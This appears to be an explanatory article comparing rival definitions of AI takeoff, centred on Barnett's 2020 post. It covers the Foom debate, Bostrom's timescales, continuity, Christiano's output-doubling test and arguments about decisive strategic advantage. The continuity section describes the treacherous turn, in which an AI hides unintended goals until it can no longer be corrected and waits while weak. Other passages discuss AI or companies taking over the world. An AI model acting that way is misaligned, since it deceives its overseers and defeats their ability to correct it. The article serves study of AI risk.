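# Matthew Barnett's "Distinguishing definitions of takeoff" and the rival meanings of fast and slow AI takeoff

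## What the post lists, and the older dispute over who pulls ahead

"AI takeoff" loosely refers to how the world changes as people develop very powerful artificial intelligence. Writers usually call takeoff fast, slow, hard, soft or continuous, but they don't agree on what these adjectives mean. One person uses "slow takeoff" to mean that decades or centuries pass between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, while another uses it to mean that the world economy doubles in four years and later doubles again in one.

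*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the meanings of AI takeoff then in use. Matthew Barnett posted it on 14 February 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. One bibliography gives the date as the 13th because the post went up a few minutes after midnight UTC. Barnett had grown confused by conversations in which people argued for a fast or a slow takeoff. When he asked them to put the claim in measurable terms, they often turned out to mean something quite different from what he had supposed.

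Barnett uses a broad working definition of takeoff, "the dynamics of the world associated with the development of powerful artificial intelligence." It leaves open how fast change happens, what level of ability counts, and whether one AI or many are involved. The definitions on his list specify these details in different ways. He gave the most space to clearly specified definitions and planned to keep updating the list as long as he thought it useful.

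Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, calls it "strong" when it far exceeds all of humanity combined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing research that improves AI, with each gain helping to produce the next. World output is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended.

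Here is the list in Barnett's order. He files the last four entries under "less common definitions".

| Entry | Whose definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, or "Foom" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Whether one AI system quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it ("soft" is the denial of this) |
| Hansonian "slow" takeoff | Robin Hanson | How evenly AI capability grows across projects |
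| Slow, moderate and fast takeoff | Nick Bostrom | Calendar time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence |
| Continuous takeoff | Barnett, building on Katja Grace | Whether AI development stays in line with past progress |
| Gradual or incremental takeoff | Critics of the word "continuous" | The same thing under a different name |
| "Paul slow" takeoff | Paul Christiano | Whether a slower doubling of world output finishes before a faster one begins |
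| No takeoff | Barnett's label | Whether economic growth ever becomes very high |
| Drexler's takeoff | Eric Drexler | Whether AI arrives as many specialised services or as one general system |
| Soft takeoff, in another sense | Tobias Baumann | How quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI rises |
| Event horizon | Yudkowsky's label for an idea of Vernor Vinge's | Whether present models of future progress break down |
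| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil | Whether AI capability follows smooth exponential curves |
| Individual or collective takeoff | Kaj Sotala | Whether one system takes off or many do |
| Semihard takeoff | Ben Goertzel | Something between soft and hard; Barnett could add nothing more |

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, saw little point in summarising all of these, since the summary would have been nearly as long as the post. He instead named three main axes along which they vary. The first, locality, is whether a single project far outpaces the rest of the world or the work stays spread over many actors. Hard takeoff, Hanson's reply to it and Drexler's services belong here, and so does Sotala's pair, though Shah did not mention it. The second is clock time, or ordinary calendar time, which Bostrom uses. The third is GDP trend extrapolation. If world output keeps growing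 at a steady percentage, no takeoff has happened, even if somebody builds a superintelligence. If the doubling time shrinks gradually, the takeoff is slow, gradual or continuous, and if the trend breaks, it is discontinuous or hard. Christiano's test and the "no takeoff" entry fit this axis well.

The scheme is useful but has some problems. It gives "hard" two meanings, a single system outrunning the world and a break in the growth curve, although the summary was meant to separate such meanings. It also puts continuous takeoff under economic growth, although Barnett defined it by the progress of AI itself. Three entries don't clearly fit any category. Baumann's definition concerns AI's share of the economy, and he allows time to be measured in economic or social change as well as in years. The event horizon is a claim about whether forecasting still works, and accelerating change is a claim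 about the shape of a capability curve. Goertzel's semihard takeoff is described too vaguely to classify. Shah acknowledged that he had left out some notions. Another reader, commenting under Barnett's post, wrote a longer list that includes several of them: economic and political time alongside physical time, the shape of the curve, the effect on people's ability to forecast, and whether front-runners become harder to overtake as they grow.

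Locality comes first here because the dispute over it is the oldest and is easy to miss when takeoff is described as "fast" or "slow".

### Hard takeoff and Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Hanson, an economist, argued about this in what became known as the AI Foom debate. In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, a single intelligence is at the centre of events, improves quickly, and becomes too competent for the rest of the world to control. Hanson expected a whole population of intelligences instead. If "soft takeoff" simply means a takeoff that isn't hard, it is a very broad category, because a takeoff qualifies by lacking any one of Yudkowsky's three features. It would include a takeoff in which ten thousand AI systems, none well ahead of the others, overran human institutions within a week.

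Yudkowsky's proposed mechanism was recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Barnett (2019) quotes in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. A hard takeoff also requires this loop to run inside one system, fast enough for that system to outpace everyone else and their machines.

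Critics have mostly disputed that step. In Barnett's account, people who expect continuous progress argue that somebody will have a machine that is not quite ultraintelligent before anyone has Good's ultraintelligent machine, so the new machine will have only a modest advantage over humanity and its existing machines combined. A small lead might still compound into a large one, but compounding growth is common, including in national economies, and does not by itself produce a sudden leap. *Utopia in the fog*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that the history of human cognitive evolution should lead us to expect an exponential takeoff in intelligence. It objects that nobody has set the argument out formally, and it offers two reasons to expect the reverse. Results in complexity theory suggest that getting better at problem-solving soon becomes very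 difficult, and economic evidence indicates that research yields less and less for the same effort. These are reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating, but they do little to count against hard takeoff, which is defined by its outcome. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky himself later suggested that a hard takeoff did not require recursive self-improvement.

Hanson predicted that capabilities would not grow extremely unevenly between projects, so no single project or small group of projects would produce a system able to outstrip everyone else. He also preferred to treat AI as an input to the economy, rather like electricity, and rejected the idea of AGI as an invention that arrives on a particular day.

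Barnett puts "slow" in quotation marks for this entry and points out that the word is inaccurate. In a paper on economic growth given machine intelligence, Hanson argued that AI could cut the doubling time of economic output to months. An economy that doubles every three months is sixteen times its original size after a year. Hanson expected this to happen through whole brain emulation, which means running copies of human brains ("ems") as software. He thought a jump to a much faster mode of growth had happened before.

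The label "slow" probably stuck to Hanson's view partly because people saw only two camps. Barnett recalls in his 2019 post that few people used to criticise Foom in public, so anyone who disagreed with it was presumed to side with Hanson. Since one camp expected an explosion, "slow" was a natural name for the other. It is still a bad name, because Hanson and Yudkowsky could have agreed on the date of every doubling of world output and still disagreed about who would own the proceeds.

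### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler reached a similar position about concentration by considering how AI systems are designed. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, AI is modular. Before anyone builds a general-purpose system, separate specialized systems will already do each of its tasks better than it can. The general-purpose system would have to compete with them, which would keep it from pulling far ahead. Hanson calls the opposite case "lumpy" AI, in which single agents outcompete the collection of services.

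The model also changes what self-improvement means. Yudkowsky's story seems to need a threshold between machines that do not improve themselves and a machine that does. Drexler sees no such threshold, because technology already helps people make better technology, so in a sense the whole world is improving itself now. Barnett describes a continuum from the entire world working to improve a system to a single local system improving only itself, with hardly any outside help. As AI research relies more on AI tools, the world moves some way along this continuum without producing a machine that one could identify as the self-improving one.

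This makes Drexler's view hard to classify with yes-or-no questions. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, compares five scenarios in a grid. Most cells contain only a yes or no, but in Drexler's row the compiler had to write a puzzled sentence saying roughly that all the AI services together improve themselves while no single agent-like AI does. That seems a fair reading. It also means that a listener can't infer someone's view on locality from "I expect recursive self-improvement" without knowing what they think is improving what.

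### Individual, collective and competing systems

Barnett considers Sotala's "individual" and "collective" takeoff roughly synonymous with the local and global sides of the Foom debate. He also lists "distributed", "diffuse", "unipolar" and "multipolar" as other words that often come up.

One reader thought that this ran together two things worth separating. The reader was almost certainly David Manheim. The comment mentions earlier work on "multi-agent Goodhart", which is the subject of the LessWrong post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, and the writer of that post claims the preprint by Manheim (2018), *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, as his own. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises for the measure. The multi-agent version concerns what happens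 when several optimisers interfere with one another.)

Manheim distinguishes three cases. In an individual takeoff, one coherent system accelerates, either through a Foom or because a single company or system comes to account for most of humanity's economic output. In a collective takeoff, many systems accelerate without competing, at least in the short term, and people benefit widely. In a multipolar takeoff, many systems also accelerate, but they actively compete.

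Manheim finds the multipolar case the most worrying. Competition gives systems a reason to improve rapidly, even services like Drexler's that have no goals of their own, and rivals of similar strength provide the feedback that makes improvement possible. He notes that human intelligence seems to have developed this way. If one competitor wins early, it will have won because its goals served winning, and he sees little reason to expect such goals to match humanity's interests. If nobody wins, the best he expects is something like Hanson's world of emulations, where the systems respect property and other rights but put every available resource into competing, each expanding until further expansion costs as much as it brings in. That would leave little for the rest of humanity. The outcome is even worse if the competition destroys more than it creates.

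The distinction is real, and Barnett's list would be better if it included it. It is less clear whether a collective takeoff is likely. Companies that sell AI already compete, and agents can clash even when their goals are compatible, which the post on multi-agent Goodhart lists as one of five kinds of failure. Nearly every takeoff with many participants may be multipolar in Manheim's sense, with "collective" describing only the fortunate exceptions.

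### Decisive strategic advantage

Barnett's list of related terms ends with "decisive strategic advantage", which the post names but does not define. This is unfortunate, because decisive strategic advantage is why people first cared about locality.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. The holder could be an AI, a company or a state, and it might never impose its will, either because it is too cautious or scrupulous to try or because it tries and fails. In the classic picture, which people still use, the advantage comes at the end of a hard takeoff. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy that follows from this picture, which is to race to build the first self-improving AGI and hope that it improves fast enough to eclipse or cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind.

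Many people concluded that without a hard takeoff, no one would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reasoned that if progress is continuous and spread over many projects, rivals will always be close behind the leader and able to combine against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. For the sake of argument, he accepted his opponents' premise that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a slogan he had heard from the alignment researcher Christiano. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be in a position to take over the world.

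Kokotajlo uses "soft" in a different sense, to describe progress that is broad and very rapid, and he leaves open how that progress ends. If soft takeoff meant only the absence of a hard takeoff, his title would come close to contradicting itself, because one AI quickly gaining the power to dominate everyone else is by definition a hard takeoff.

The argument starts with military history, where Kokotajlo rates nations on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points on that scale gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. He claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples include the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910, and the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the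 industrial era. If history sped up by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to answer the usual objection that a project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, so it can draw on the public stock and its own hoard, but not on its rivals' hoards. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. He expects humans and their institutions to stay about as leaky as they are now, and notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. A leader also doesn't need to sell its secrets to survive, because investors and parent companies will fund an AI laboratory through years of losses. England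 tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep in a whole economy than in a laboratory.

Kokotajlo's arithmetic looks wrong at one point. In his illustrative scenario, the leader's margin narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, though he may have had a faster pace in mind by that stage. For six months to equal the 30 years he needs, the speed-up would have to reach sixtyfold.

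Kokotajlo found the serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2019, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. As an invented example, suppose the runner-up gains 100 ideas a year and trails by 300, so the leader is three years ahead, and domination requires a lead of 30 years. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the runner-up gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the 300-idea lead shrinks to less than four months. The lead needed for domination also shrinks, from 30 years to 3, but 3 years at the new pace is 3,000 ideas. The leader still has only a tenth of what it needs.

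If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader's gap in ideas would widen while its lead in time stayed the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. But if the leader gets only 10% of its new ideas from its own research and the rest from public sources, its lead in time shrinks dramatically, because most of the acceleration then comes from public ideas, which act like a wind pushing both cars equally.

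A commenter on the review thought that the correction merely adjusted the model's time margins, but Kokotajlo thought it did more damage to his argument. He agreed that a soft takeoff might still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but he held that the argument now pointed nearly the other way, because a strong automatic force works against such an advantage to the extent that progress is distributed. He seems right about that. The remaining case for concentration depends on details such as whether spying and leaking speed up as much as research does, which he doubted, and how much of the important research one organisation does. He guessed that doing 30% of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano thought it quite possible that a major power would pull ahead and win a war easily, but he didn't think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied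 that a company need not fight a government if it can take the government over from inside, through lobbying and worse methods.

Barnett had made a compatible point in 2019, linking to Kokotajlo's original post. Rifles improved a little each decade, with no sudden jump that he knew of, yet the nations rich enough to manufacture them had a large strategic advantage over those that were not. Steady progress in a technology therefore doesn't guarantee an even distribution of power. Progress may also not stay steady for long once someone has a decisive advantage. According to a note on the wiki page comparing scenarios, a decisive advantage without a discontinuity is unstable, because whoever held one could probably cause a discontinuity soon afterwards.

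## Speed by the calendar and smoothness against past trends

Two people can agree that one project will pull far ahead of the rest but disagree about whether this will take a weekend or fifty years. Bostrom counts only the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

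Bostrom cared about calendar time because it affects how people can respond. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments and other institutions time to react to new developments, and people could test each slightly more powerful system without risking everything on the test. If it took only a few hours, neither would be possible, and the outcome would depend on what happened inside the leading project, as in a hard takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar worry, that major challenges will arrive far too fast for human institutions, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

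### Problems with Bostrom's clock

Bostrom's bands leave gaps, so a three-week takeoff doesn't fall into any of them. The Global Priorities Project uses nearly the same measure but counts months as fast and years as slow, so it would call a six-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

A single total also doesn't show how the time is divided. Bostrom places a "crossover" between his two endpoints, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Katja Grace, a researcher at the project AI Impacts, tried to illustrate this in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A company at that stage is a long way from crossover,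 and Grace thought Bostrom had given too little reason to expect an AI project to get there quickly. If it took nine years to reach crossover and a week to get from there to strong superintelligence, the takeoff would count as moderate by Bostrom's total, although the last week would be as abrupt as anything Yudkowsky described.

The starting point is harder to define than the bands. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses self-driving cars to illustrate the difficulty. A car must be adequate at its weakest skill before it is safe enough to drive in all circumstances, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first system to match people at every intellectual task would probably be far ahead of them at many. Much of the upheaval could therefore be over before the point from which Bostrom measures takeoff.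 Baumann avoids thresholds like "human-level" because he expects AI to overtake people in some domains and not others.

A later Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds uses an earlier starting point. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. This seems like an improvement because it includes the period when AI is below human level but already matters a great deal.

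Other critics object to using calendar time at all. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring how much useful work on AI alignment humanity can do between human-level and superhuman AI. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, one year would hold a century's worth of today's research. The post suggests some rough measures, such as the number of AI safety papers published in the interval or the economic output that humans produce during it, but only as illustrations. Barnett also notes that alignment work is harder to measure than time. Moreover, faster research doesn't make legislatures or treaty negotiations a hundred times faster, and Bostrom used calendar time partly with such institutions in mind. Counting research makes sense for someone worried about unsolved technical problems, but calendar time is probably the better measure if the concern is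 government.

Barnett gives no duration for Goertzel's "semihard" takeoff. More recently, in Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, Goertzel suggested that radically superhuman AI could follow human-level AI within a few years. That would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's bands.

### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

A takeoff that is short by the calendar can still involve a large amount of progress. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which its makers have since revised, gave a median date of November 2027 for an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, and April 2028, five months later, for one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It estimated that human researchers working alone would need 95 years to get from the first to the second, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

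Grace and her colleagues had already used years of progress as a unit, to study the history of technology. In their definition, a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of extra years the old trend would have needed to get there:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

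AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses an example to show how it measures discontinuities in years of progress at the past rate. Suppose the best result five years ago was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and someone now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It puts a 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years, below both thresholds.

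Because of the subtraction, a field can stand still for a century, then make the whole century's expected progress in a day, and still have a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts also sets aside quantities that rise from zero, because the first example of anything is infinitely far above a trend of zero. The number of Xootr scooters, for example, rose more on the day the first one was made than in all previous history. The first AGI will be the same kind of jump in the number of AGIs, so that number can't be used to judge whether takeoff was continuous.

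Barnett inverted Grace's concept by calling a takeoff continuous if the development of competent, powerful AI roughly follows the path expected from past progress. He took the word "continuous" from Shah's newsletter. His definition is less precise than Grace's measure, which gives a number. A 95-year jump would clearly fail his test, but he doesn't say whether a five-year jump would.

The 2019 post, *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, adds that in a continuous takeoff, no single project suddenly builds an AI much more competent than any earlier project's. Barnett treats this as a restatement, but it is a slightly different condition. A sudden fall in the price of computing could lift every laboratory well above the old trend at once, without any of them pulling ahead of the others. The definition in his 2020 list includes only the comparison with past progress.

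### Why continuous need not mean slow

Barnett preferred "continuous" to "slow" or "soft" because he thought the calendar time from AGI to superintelligence mattered less than whether single projects would break with earlier trends. His example was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. GANs went from poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. No project leapt far ahead during those four years. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, and the improvements came quickly. Barnett expected video to progress in the same way, from simple low-resolution clips to high definition, and wrote in late 2019 that it would be unusual if somebody produced high-definition video with GANs right then.

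Continuity in this sense also allows large gaps in power, as with the rifle, and recursive self-improvement.

Whether takeoff is continuous affects how to make AI safe. Writers on AI risk call it a treacherous turn when an AI with goals its makers didn't intend behaves well while it is weak, then turns against them once they can no longer modify it. Developers could take extreme care that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could deal with deceptive systems as they appear, by noticing that something is wrong and shutting them down. If a new AI might suddenly become far more capable than everything else, only extreme care will do, because its makers must get its values right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, each AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones that monitor it, so Barnett thought that dealing with problems as they arose was much more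 promising. He expected failures to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than like world domination. He therefore argued that researchers should concentrate on problems that they can't solve as they come up.

The argument depends on deceptive systems giving themselves away while they are still weak, but a system that expected to lose would have reason to wait.

A sequence of small steps is also much less reassuring if people don't have time to learn from each system's failures before the next one arrives. Barnett had played down this need for calendar time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a debate in which Yudkowsky pressed the point. Christiano had argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano was tacitly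 assuming "before" meant five years before and not five days.

### Which trend, and which measure?

Some readers thought "gradual" or "incremental" would describe Barnett's idea better than "continuous". In mathematics, a continuous curve has no gaps, but it can be extremely steep. For example, f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000t)), with t in years, is continuous, yet it climbs from under 1% of its final height to over 99% in less than four days. This is a problem with the name more than the definition, since a curve that stayed flat for years and then shot up would fail Barnett's test. "Gradual" isn't obviously better, because GANs improved too fast for that word to fit.

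An intelligence explosion in which each step is only a little faster than the one before is harder to classify. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, but would be much like one from our point of view if growth sped up enough.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), felt that people often used "discontinuity" to misdescribe his position. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports a conversation in which he explains that he expects new kinds of system to come online with very steep learning curves, some so steep that a system passes all of human knowledge in an afternoon. Leaps while a system learns are not his main prediction. He gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody claims that its learning curve had massive jumps, but its makers had taken apart and rebuilt an earlier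 design, and the new system had a much steeper learning curve. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, not a jump during training. By that definition, the afternoon Soares describes would be a very large discontinuity.

The industrial revolution is a bigger problem for the definition itself. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so anyone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth. Barnett concedes that his definition has a problem if Hanson is right that history consists of a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. A jump to a new mode would break the trend even if similar jumps had happened before, so Hanson's "slow" takeoff would not be continuous.

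Whether progress looks continuous can depend on how far back the trend goes. The Astral Codex Ten account reproduces a long-run graph of British economic output and jokes that the industrial revolution is nowhere to be seen, only a smooth exponential curve. AI Impacts counts one surprising data point as a discontinuity, but after two in a row its researchers generally treat the faster pace as the new trend. That is sensible for historical data, but in a takeoff it means that the same rate of progress can count as a discontinuity at first and as continuous soon afterwards.

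The choice of measure matters at least as much. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injuries, and a new machine could show a large jump on one but ordinary progress on another. It left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

People disagree about which measures of AI progress matter. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT language models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a standard test called Penn Treebank. The writer Gwern answered that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with this score, because the model could do things that the score doesn't measure and that nobody had predicted from it. The Astral Codex Ten account gives a simplified example in which an AI's perplexity falls by one point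 a year, and the AI is useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. Its abilities change suddenly even though its perplexity falls gradually.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to graph, and thought there might be smooth trend lines even as the world ended. He compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game in which somebody points to a smooth trend beneath the jumps in the abilities we can see, then tells us to expect those abilities to be smooth too.

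Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to use gradualist methods to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its results on any current benchmark, and he said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. In a related reply, AI Impacts argues that a new ability important enough to transform the economy should also cause a jump in some broader quantity that people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

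Christiano's challenge is fair, because a prediction of sudden change is hard to test if it never says what will change. But the challenge also applies to his own side, because "takeoff will be continuous" has no definite meaning until somebody says which measure will stay on trend and what period the trend is drawn from. Historical comparisons don't settle the matter either. The Astral Codex Ten account illustrates this with a joke that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. Yudkowsky prefers comparisons to nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, while Christiano prefers chess engines and ships.

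### The event horizon and accelerating change

Barnett discusses two older ideas alongside continuity. Both come from a Yudkowsky essay, published by MIRI (2007), that divides thinking about the "singularity" into three schools, the third being the intelligence explosion. One of the two, the event horizon, starts from the claim that technology will soon produce minds smarter than ours. Its strong form holds that you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. On this view, the future after smarter-than-human AI is completely unpredictable.

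Barnett calls such a breakdown of forecasting essentially the opposite of continuous takeoff. That is slightly too strong, because the two could occur together. A spectator who can't guess a chess computer's next move can still extrapolate the ratings of chess computers. Likewise, AI's abilities could stay on trend by every measure we have even as it became impossible to predict how AI would use them.

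If forecasts break down, powerful AI could arrive without warning, and safety plans that assume continuity would fail. Barnett adds that social pressure might keep people from acting in time even if they saw rapid change coming. He attributes this point to the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he says many readers misread as being only about unpredictability.

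Accelerating change, Kurzweil's view, is much closer to continuous takeoff. It holds that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology, and that we underestimate future change because we expect about as much as we have already lived through. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Barnett considers this narrower than continuous takeoff, because his definition allows any shape that past progress supports, including a straight line.

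Yudkowsky doubted that such curves would continue once the minds they are used to predict exist. He took Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every eighteen months, and imagined researchers who think a million times as fast as humans. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If thinking were the only thing that took time, they would produce the next generation of chips in about 47 seconds. Other bottlenecks would certainly slow them down, but there is no obvious reason it would still take them eighteen months.

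TechRadar reports Goertzel's account of Kurzweil's forecast, in which human-level AI comes by 2029 and massively superhuman AI by 2045. Progress over those sixteen years follows a smooth curve, but a takeoff of that length falls between moderate and slow in Bostrom's definitions, which are based on elapsed time.

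## Speed measured by economic output

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano defined slow and fast takeoff solely by how fast the world economy grows. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Similarly, he wrote, in a slow takeoff output should double over eight years before it doubles over two. The definition doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives or on the trend in AI's abilities.

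An economy that doubles every n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. That is about 9% for an eight-year doubling, about 19% for four years, about 41% for two years and 100% for one year. World output has lately doubled about every 20 years, which is growth of roughly 3.5% a year. The four-year doubling in even a "slow" takeoff is therefore more than five times as fast as the growth people are used to.

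### Why slow can mean sooner

Christiano chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and because a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an effect on the world. So he expects that before anyone builds AI that can double the economy in a year, somebody will have built AI that can make it grow by, say, 50%. He guessed that the gap would be years rather than months or decades. In his account of a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%.

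Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time extremely powerful AI arrives. In a long online discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. A slow takeoff does bring the impact sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so they expect the big effects at a later date. For example, one person might expect an economic boom from 2038 and superintelligence in 2045, while another expects superintelligence in 2030 with no boom before it. The believer in slow takeoff is then the one who expects little to have changed by 2031. Christiano's claim holds only when both sides agree on the date of superintelligence, and they often disagree about it.

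Christiano later gave a simple model of how fast AI would have to spread for his test to classify a takeoff as fast or slow. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3). Four years before that year began, AI was producing 1/81 as much as humans, so the economy grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff is just barely slow.

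In the same model, if AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output is only half of human output. The economy has grown by just 50% in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast in Christiano's sense. It is also continuous when measured by AI output, which stays exactly on trend. Christiano expects AI and people to complement each other at least somewhat, which would make the economy respond earlier and the takeoff slower than in this model.

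### What history shows

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines whether a fast takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented. It uses estimates of past world output from Wikipedia to calculate, at each date, how long the economy had taken to double. It then checks whether, before that doubling began, the economy had ever doubled in at most four times as long.

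The researchers found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records for that period are very sparse, so they had to extrapolate. At the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

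The period after 1300 was also a near miss. World output doubled between 1300 and 1600. It had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also shrank between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was probably recovery.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because it counts as a slow takeoff under this version of the test, which uses longer doubling times. Christiano had meant to set a threshold more abrupt than any plausible precedent. When somebody pointed out the prehistoric cases, he agreed that he had been wrong, although he suspected that better data would make them look less sudden. The two cases show that a fourfold jump in the pace of growth is possible, but they are weak evidence about AI because they depend on guesses about the output of farmers and foragers who left no records.

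### Worlds that never speed up

In this test, "before" has to mean that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval starts, which is how AI Impacts applied the rule. If the intervals could overlap, a one-year doubling of world output would also produce a doubling over every four-year period that includes that year, as long as output didn't shrink in the years around it. For this reason, one reader of Christiano's essay at first thought the definition was true of any growing economy.

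A harder problem arises if the one-year doubling never comes. According to Barnett, Christiano defines fast takeoff as the negation of slow takeoff. Taken literally, this would make a world that grows at 3% a year forever a fast takeoff, because it never has a four-year doubling. Barnett sensibly treats such worlds as a third possibility, "no takeoff", but then fast can't simply be the negation of slow. The test has to apply only to histories that contain a one-year doubling.

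Barnett gives "no takeoff" two different thresholds. When he introduces the term in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, it means the belief that output will never double in one year. In the entry itself, it means the belief that growth won't accelerate to a very high level, "perhaps >30%" in a year, after the development of AI. Growth that peaked at 50% a year would therefore count as a takeoff only under the second threshold. Ten years at 50% would make the economy almost 58 times as large, so the 30% threshold is much closer to what most people would mean. It is still arbitrary, since a decade of growth at 25% would multiply output more than nine times and count as no takeoff under either threshold.

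Barnett names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. He also cites an Effective Altruism Foundation post suggesting that growth rates may already have peaked. Growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet, which people might have expected to transform the economy.

### AI's share of the economy

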